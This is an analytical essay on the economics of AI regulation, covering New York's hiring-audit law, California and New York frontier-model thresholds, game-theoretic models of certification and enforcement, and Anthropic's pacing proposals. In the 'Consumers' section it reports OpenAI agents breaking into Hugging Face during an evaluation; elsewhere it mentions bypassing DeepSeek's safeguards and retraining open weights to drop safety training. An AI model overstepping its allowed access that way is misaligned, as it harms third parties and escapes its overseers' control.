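New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is one of the first laws anywhere to require audits of AI. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool.

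The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 / 40 = 0.75. The law requires the audit and disclosure of its results but sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with poor results.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports, from fewer than 5 percent of the employers, and 13 notices.

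The rest may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An applicant who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, believes its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

Employers also have a reason to interpret the law narrowly. A published ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, while an employer that posts nothing risks a fine of at most $1,500 per violation, and only if someone notices. City officials rarely noticed violations. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

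The Los Angeles restaurant grades worked much better as a disclosure rule because, where posting was compulsory, a restaurant with no grade in its window looked suspicious. In New York, applicants can infer almost nothing from a missing audit, so they have no reason to prefer employers that publish one.

The law is also a poor test of whether trust increases use, because the job applicants who might distrust a hiring tool do not decide whether to buy it. They could avoid employers that use one, but most people who need a job will not. The law could affect adoption mainly by making employers more or less willing to use such tools, and counts of posted audits do not measure that willingness. The law does show that passing a transparency rule does not ensure that buyers or users get the information.

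### Size thresholds in California and New York

American legislators have used exemptions to avoid much of the burden on new firms that worries critics of the AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of the most powerful models and sorts them by computing power and revenue:

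| Developer | Main duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| No model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | None |
| A model above that level, but annual revenue of $500 million or less | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| A model above that level and revenue over $500 million | The same, and also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks |

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The legislature had first defined large developers by how much they spent on computing, but it agreed with Hochul to use California's revenue threshold of $500 million instead. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

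The revenue threshold addresses the burden of fixed compliance costs on small firms. Suppose writing and maintaining a safety plan costs $2 million a year. That is 40 percent of revenue for a start-up that earns $5 million, but 0.4 percent for a company that earns $500 million. A firm just below the threshold has little reason to limit its growth to avoid a cost that small.

Even without the exemption, these laws would probably keep out few newcomers. Training a model with 10²⁶ calculations costs at least tens of millions of dollars, so anyone who can afford it can usually afford to write a safety plan. The revenue condition may matter more as computing gets cheaper, because more firms will cross the fixed limit of 10²⁶ calculations and many of them will have little revenue.

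However, revenue is a rough guide to danger, because a well-funded laboratory can train a very powerful model before it sells anything. In California, such a laboratory would have only the lighter duties. Buyers also get less information about smaller developers, the ones they are least likely to know. California's thresholds spare small firms the cost of the rules but leave those firms without a legal standard to cite when customers ask whether their models are safe.

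## Competition between safety-focused and unregulated AI providers

Little evidence so far suggests that customers choose an AI provider because it is safe, or leave one because of a bad safety record. ChatGPT kept growing through a series of security incidents at OpenAI, and Anthropic's success with businesses is easier to explain by the quality of its models than by its reputation for caution. This is a problem for safety-focused providers, which spend money on testing and safeguards and promote these as a reason to choose them. Some of their rivals are unregulated because a given rule does not cover their location, size or method of distributing models.

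### A certified firm and a cheap rival

In the worked example near the start, every buyer understood the certificate. The safe product was worth 100 euros to a user and cost 70 to supply, while the unsafe one was worth 20 and cost 10. Certification cost a fixed 300,000 euros. Suppose one certified firm charges 90 euros and an unsafe rival without a certificate charges 30. Some of the 30,000 buyers ignore certificates and assume any product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so they value both at (100 + 20) / 2 = 60 euros.

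| Buyer | Expected gain from the certified product | Expected gain from the rival | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at certificates | 100 − 90 = 10 | 20 − 30 = −10 | Certified |
| Ignores certificates | 60 − 90 = −30 | 60 − 30 = 30 | Rival |

The second buyer expects to gain 30 euros and actually loses 10. If the product is a credence good, she may never find out.

The certified firm earns 20 euros per customer, so it needs 15,000 customers, or half the market, to recover its 300,000-euro fee. The rival also earns 20 euros per customer but pays no fee. If the market splits evenly, the rival makes 300,000 euros and the certified firm breaks even.

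If only 9,000 buyers look at certificates, the certified firm would recover just 270,000 euros even at a price of 100 euros, so it would leave the market. The 9,000 careful buyers would then buy nothing, and the other 21,000 would buy the unsafe product. The table shows how different rules change this outcome.

| Rule | Buy the certified product | Buy the unsafe product | Buy nothing | Certified firm's profit (euros) |
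|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21,000 | 9,000 | Leaves |
| Public bodies must buy certified products for 7,000 of the other users | 16,000 | 14,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Effective ban on uncertified products, known to all buyers | 30,000 | 0 | 0 | 300,000 |
| Effective ban, unknown to buyers who ignore certificates | 0 | 0 | 30,000 | Leaves |

In the last row, buyers who have not heard of the ban still think a product is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and they won't pay 90 euros for it. The ban removes the unsafe product without creating enough demand for the safe one. A procurement rule avoids this problem because the public body chooses the product and nobody has to persuade the users.

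Liability is unlikely to drive the rival out of the market when users seldom notice the fault. An unsafe product leaves a user 80 euros worse off than a safe one. If the rival had to compensate a quarter of its users for this, it would pay 20 euros per user on average, which is its whole margin. But it could raise its price to 60 euros without losing any of the buyers who ignore certificates, which would increase its margin to 50 euros. Liability would then drive it out only if it had to compensate more than 62.5 percent of its users (50 / 80).

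A weakly enforced ban has the same problem. At 60 euros, the rival earns 50 × 21,000 = 1.05 million euros. If it had a one in twenty chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed 21 million euros to deter it, and a small firm could not pay that much.

### Why a regulator would bother to enforce

The example assumes that regulators enforce the rules. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) used evolutionary game theory to study when they would. In their model, users decide whether to adopt AI, developers whether to make it safe, and regulators whether to enforce the rules. Members of each group copy whichever of their peers are doing best.

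In one simulation, a developer earns 4 units when someone uses its product, and making the product safe costs it 0.5. An unsafe developer pays a fine of 1.5 if its regulator enforces the rules. If everyone uses AI, safety is more profitable for developers once more than a third of regulators enforce (0.5 / 1.5). But a regulator also earns 4 whenever people use AI, whether or not it enforces, and enforcement costs it 0.5. So regulators stop enforcing and developers stop complying, however large the fine. Users then adopt AI only if an unsafe system is still better than none.

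Governments could pay regulators for catching offenders. If the net reward is 1.5, enforcement is worthwhile for them only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Once most developers comply, there are too few offenders to catch, so enforcement lapses and unsafe products return. In some simulations, this cycle continues indefinitely.

Discerning users, who use AI only when its regulator has a good record, can break the cycle because a regulator that stops enforcing loses its income from them. The regulator is then better off enforcing as long as more than one user in eight is discerning (0.5 / 4), even when there are no violators to catch. If enforcement costs 5 units instead of 0.5, the regulator also needs a large reward, even if all users are discerning. Discerning users may then go without AI that would have benefited them despite its faults.

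The assumption that regulators' income depends on AI use fits private auditors and certification bodies better than a government agency with a fixed budget. The model also assumes that users know how well a regulator does its job, which is a demanding assumption given that most people in the Melbourne survey did not know of any AI law in their country. The model leaves out price competition and does not allow developers to move abroad to escape a strict regulator, which Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge real companies might do.

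Users could also check the product themselves. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trusting a developer as checking its work less often. Suppose a developer earns 4 units in each of ten rounds, safety costs 1 per round, and there is no penalty for unsafe products. A safe developer earns 3 per round, while an unsafe one earns 4 from users who never check but averages only 0.4 from those who check and leave after one round. The safe developer therefore earns more if over 28 percent of users check.

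Checking whether an AI product is safe takes time, though, and each user would rather leave it to others. Once most products are safe, users who never check do better, and others copy them. Bashir and colleagues find that AI stays both safe and widely used only when penalties exceed the cost of safety and occasional checks remain practical for users.

Journalists and reviewers can do some of the checking for users. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models this without a government regulator. With the same figures as before, if all users follow an outlet that is right with probability *q*, a safe developer earns 4*q* − 1 on average and an unsafe one earns 4(1 − *q*). The safe developer therefore earns more if the outlet is right more than 62.5 percent of the time. Cooperation still collapses in the model if good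 information costs users too much.

### Two firms and a certificate few people understand

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models competition between two firms that each choose a reliable or an unreliable AI model, then set their prices. The reliable model prevents errors worth *v* to each user, but it is slower, which lowers its value to the user by *ℓ*. It also costs the firm an extra *c* per user plus a fixed amount *F*. The firm can buy a truthful certificate, but only a share *λ* of users understand it. Everyone who uses the reliable model benefits from it, but only users who understand the certificate will pay for that benefit in advance.

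Users also have habits and preferences unrelated to quality, such as a familiar interface. The strength of these is *t*. A reliable firm facing an unreliable one makes a profit of

(3*t* + *λv* − *ℓ* − *c*)² / 18*t* − *F*

In the full model, a firm can spend more on certification to increase *λ*. For simplicity, the table holds *λ* fixed and includes the certificate in the fixed cost, with *t* = 10, *v* = 20, *ℓ* = 2, *c* = 4 and *F* = 2. If both firms are unreliable, each earns *t*/2 = 5.

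| Users who understand the certificate | Market share of a lone reliable firm | Its profit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 1.2 | Both unreliable |
| 30% | 50% | 3.0 | Both unreliable |
| 60% | 60% | 5.2 | One reliable |
| 100% | 73% | 8.8 | Both reliable |

In the second row, a reliable firm would win half the market and create a net benefit of 5 for users and firms together, but no firm chooses to become reliable. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. Clearer certificates can end it by raising *λ*. Liability can also end it by making the unreliable model more expensive to supply. In the second row, 6 units of expected liability per user would have the same effect as raising the share who understand from 30 to 60 percent, because 0.30 × 20 = 6. Liability can therefore work where buyers understand little, if someone can trace the harm to the provider.

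A minimum standard would make both firms reliable, but both would pay the fixed cost, so the standard is worthwhile only if *v* exceeds *ℓ* + *c* + 2*F* = 10. Software that gives legal advice might meet that condition, but a tool for drafting party invitations probably would not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that standards should depend on what the software is used for.

The trap arises even though the certificate is always truthful. The model cannot show whether rules increase total use or reduce the number of suppliers, because it fixes the number of firms at two and assumes that every user buys from one of them.

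### Consumers

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation group METR found in its August investigation that about 700 of them had joined the attack. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Consumer use of both OpenAI's and Google's chatbots had meanwhile grown by about half in a year:

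| | October 2025 | Autumn 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, weekly users | over 800 million | 1.2 billion | about 50% |
| Gemini app, monthly users | 650 million | over 1 billion | about 54% |

The ChatGPT figures come from Tech.eu and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and the Gemini figures from PPC Land. A naive difference-in-differences with Google as the comparison group would put the effect of the incidents at −4 percentage points. This is very weak evidence, because the companies count users differently and much of the growth probably came before July. OpenAI's figure also dates from 29 September, before the company had disclosed some of the cases. The data make it unlikely that users had left en masse by then, but growth could have slowed somewhat without it showing in these figures.

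Customers may also have had little personal reason to leave. The July attack harmed Hugging Face, and an earlier breach affected an Australian government health portal, but neither harmed someone who used ChatGPT to plan meals. Certificates and disclosure rules rely on buyers to protect themselves, so they do little to prevent harm to outsiders, even when buyers fully understand them. Preventing such harm requires fines, liability or a ban.

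Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters, faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Futurism reported that the company, once valued at more than $1 billion, declared bankruptcy in October 2026. In December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval.

The lawsuits came from bereaved families and don't show that users had lost trust, so the bankruptcy is weak evidence that the market punished an unsafe product. The company had also barred under-18s from open-ended chats in late 2025, and Google had hired its founders in 2024. The lawsuits, the ban or the loss of the founders could each have weakened the business. The case shows a limit of liability, since a bankrupt company can pay victims only what it has left. The service is due to continue under its new owner.

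### Businesses and governments

Large organisations employ people to examine suppliers, so they should be better than consumers at recognising safety. They can also require it as a condition of purchase. American federal agencies, for example, generally require cloud services to have an information security authorisation called FedRAMP. The requirement works like a minimum standard for suppliers that want to sell to those agencies, but they can still sell to everyone else without meeting it.

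The main international certificate for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. An outside auditor checks whether an organisation has sound procedures for assessing risks, assigning responsibility and correcting problems. The auditor does not test whether a particular model gives reliable answers, so the certificate is closer to the AI Act's quality management system than to a product test.

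Anthropic obtained the certificate in January 2025, and Amazon's cloud division, Google Cloud and Microsoft also have it for some of their services. It therefore cannot help a buyer choose among them, much as eBay's badge mattered less where many sellers had one. The certificate may help a small supplier win a purchasing department's approval, though it would cost that supplier more per customer than it costs a large one.

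Government bans on the Chinese company DeepSeek show buyers acting on distrust. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones and that people could download or use in a free app. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app within days. Australia, Taiwan and several American states banned it from government devices, and South Korea stopped new downloads of the app for about two months.

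These governments worried mainly about users' data reaching China. Microsoft and Amazon soon offered the same R1 model on their own servers, which removed that worry without making the model's answers any safer. Only the host changed, so this is close to a controlled comparison. It suggests that many business customers were willing to use the model once a company they trusted handled the data.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a newer version of R1 and reported in September 2025 that it complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. It also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January. The Center has an interest in promoting American AI, but reporting the growth in downloads does little to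 serve that interest. The growth shows that official distrust did not stop the models from spreading.

### What Anthropic's sales can show

Anthropic is the obvious test of whether safety attracts customers, because it has made caution part of its identity. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes the company's aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 percent. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) says that by September 2026 Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters in a row.

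Capability is the simplest explanation for Anthropic's gains. Menlo estimated that Anthropic had 54 percent of the market for coding, where its models were especially strong. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, companies that changed models did so mainly for better performance. Low prices can't explain the gains, since Anthropic's models were often more expensive than the alternatives. Safety may still have mattered to some customers, such as banks, and careful training may make a model more reliable at work, but the sales figures don't measure these effects separately.

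Some safeguards may even drive customers away. Anthropic restricted access to its Fable model and required that customers' data be kept for a time. Breunig (2026), in *Fable & The End of the Free Lunch*, writes that these measures "spooked enough companies" into reconsidering where they send their data. The Information has also reported that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen restricted their use of Anthropic over data fears. Keeping customers' data lets a provider look for misuse, but customers see it as a risk to their secrets.

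Providers also compete on price. According to Breunig, GLM 5.2, which came out in the same week as Fable, costs about a ninth as much and is good enough for routine coding. A gap like this probably comes mostly from the size of the models rather than spending on safety, so the prices of 90 and 30 euros in the worked example are not an estimate of what safety costs. Many companies now divide their work between expensive and cheap models, so a provider with strong safeguards can keep the hardest tasks but lose most of the volume.

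A better test would copy the eBay study, which compared identical listings with and without a badge. A cloud company could offer the same AI model at the same price to all its business customers and show an independent safety rating to only some of them, chosen at random. Unlike the label experiments, this would measure what companies bought.

Safety practices may benefit AI companies more through recruitment than through customers. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) uses recruitment as its chief example of a "Race to the Top". Amodei writes that when candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in it, and that customers "sometimes" have a similar effect. Amodei heads the company that benefits, but still gives customers a smaller role. Researchers who can judge safety work are presumably better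 than most buyers at rewarding it.

### How downloadable models escape the rules

A company that offers a model only through its own servers can watch for misuse, correct faults and cut off customers. It loses that control when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then copy the weights, run the model on their own computers and retrain it to ignore its safety training. The developer cannot recall the copies or see how people use them, so a duty to monitor the model after release achieves little.

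Rules on developers have gaps for this reason:

- **Location.** The AI Act applies on paper to foreign developers that put models on the EU market, but a fine is hard to collect from a company with no office or assets there.
- **Modification.** Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that alters someone else's general-purpose model usually becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.
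- **Size.** Computing thresholds like California's leave out smaller models, including many that are useful enough to compete for ordinary work.

The Act also exempts the developers of many openly published models from some documentation duties, unless the models pose systemic risk. This lowers the cost of entry for these developers and for start-ups that build on their models.

Rules on use reach further. A company that turns a downloaded model into hiring software for the European market takes on the provider's duties, even if someone else trained the model. Rules on use also reach cloud companies that host models and public bodies that buy them. Regulators can enforce the rules against these organisations because they have addresses, assets and reputations. A criminal with a powerful computer will ignore CE marking requirements, so for the most dangerous abilities, the decision that matters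 is whether the developer publishes the weights at all.

How safety regulation affects competition depends on the buyer. Unregulated providers are partly shut out of selling to hospitals and banks that must use compliant systems, but a freelance programmer can download whichever model is cheapest. Strict duties on developers may therefore push price-sensitive users towards models with fewer safeguards, so total AI use could rise while the regulated share falls.

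### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Amodei published the second essay on 30 November 2026, with an outline for a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The main proposals, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) summarise them in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, are:

- compulsory risk assessments and independent audits
- outside evaluators working inside AI companies
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one
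- government power to block training or releases

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry uses regulation for its own benefit. He argued that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially a lab with a single family of models, and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

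Anthropic's June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require frontier developers to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Almost all of these are fixed compliance costs, and the GDPR studies suggest that such costs keep new firms out.

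The timing also invites suspicion. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first proposed to slow it, and was preparing to go public. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) allows that the proposal may be sincere but adds that a slower pace would help the leading companies strategically. They would gain less from keeping start-ups out than from pausing a race that costs them billions. Albergotti (2026) interprets the proposal similarly in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*.

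Amodei's best reply is that no company can safely slow down alone. If one lab waits 90 days and its rivals don't, it loses customers and the danger remains. A law that binds everyone removes that disadvantage. Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) connects to commercial pressure. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says it used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues.

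VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. Careful firms may also want rules to protect themselves from the damage a rival's accident could do to them, as in the robotaxi market. This motive is self-interested, but it is not regulatory capture.

Some critics think Anthropic is doing far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, writes that the inadequacy of the 14-day wait "very nearly makes me speechless". Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

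### The antitrust suit

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their models, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The suit relies largely on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published the first essay and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with it.

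The plaintiffs' argument is strong in principle. Competition law forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they offer customers, and good intentions are usually no defence. OpenAI's Sam Altman also wrote that the company did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" to begin safety work. The companies can answer that publicly endorsing an essay is not a contract, and that nobody named a date or a speed. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, which suggests an effort to stay within the law but also shows that he saw the legal risk.

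The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally protects rivals who lobby together, even for rules that would hurt competition. A mandatory waiting period could therefore slow the product as much as a private agreement and still be legal. The advantage of a mandatory wait is that elected officials would decide whether the safety was worth the delay. As of 3 October, no court had certified the case as a class action, according to Levine's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026).

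### Telling capture from concern for safety

A company can sincerely believe in a rule that also makes it money, so the details of what it asks for, especially who would bear the cost, are more informative than its motives. Amodei's outline is for frontier developers, and Anthropic's own wait covers only models that advance the frontier. Under a law written that way, a start-up two years behind could carry on as before while the leaders waited, which considerably weakens Sacks's charge. The charge would be much stronger if the final law covered the small custom models that Sacks mentions. But a law that exempts them also exempts many of the downloadable models with the fewest safeguards, so sparing small firms makes the law less effective at improving safety.

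Some details of Anthropic's framework are hard to explain as regulatory capture. A company that wanted paperwork to keep rivals out would prefer to choose a lenient auditor. The Decoder reports that Anthropic proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent this, and would let the government block risky models, including Anthropic's own. Anthropic also thinks Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules are at least as strict. These are still proposals, and a company may offer to accept strict rules in a law it does not expect to pass.

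A more revealing test would be to offer the large companies an equally safe rule that is easier on small ones. The government could pay for evaluations and recover the money through a charge on each developer's revenue. Like the per-user charge in the worked example, this would not crowd out small suppliers. A company worried about accidents should accept the rule, while one that wanted protection from new rivals would have reason to resist it.

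If Congress passes such a law, its results will matter more than anyone's motives. Regulators could track the rate of serious incidents relative to use and the number of companies that reach the frontier. If the incident rate fell and new companies kept reaching the frontier, the charge of regulatory capture would look weak, even if Anthropic had profited. If the rate did not change and no new company reached the frontier, customers would have paid for protection they did not get.
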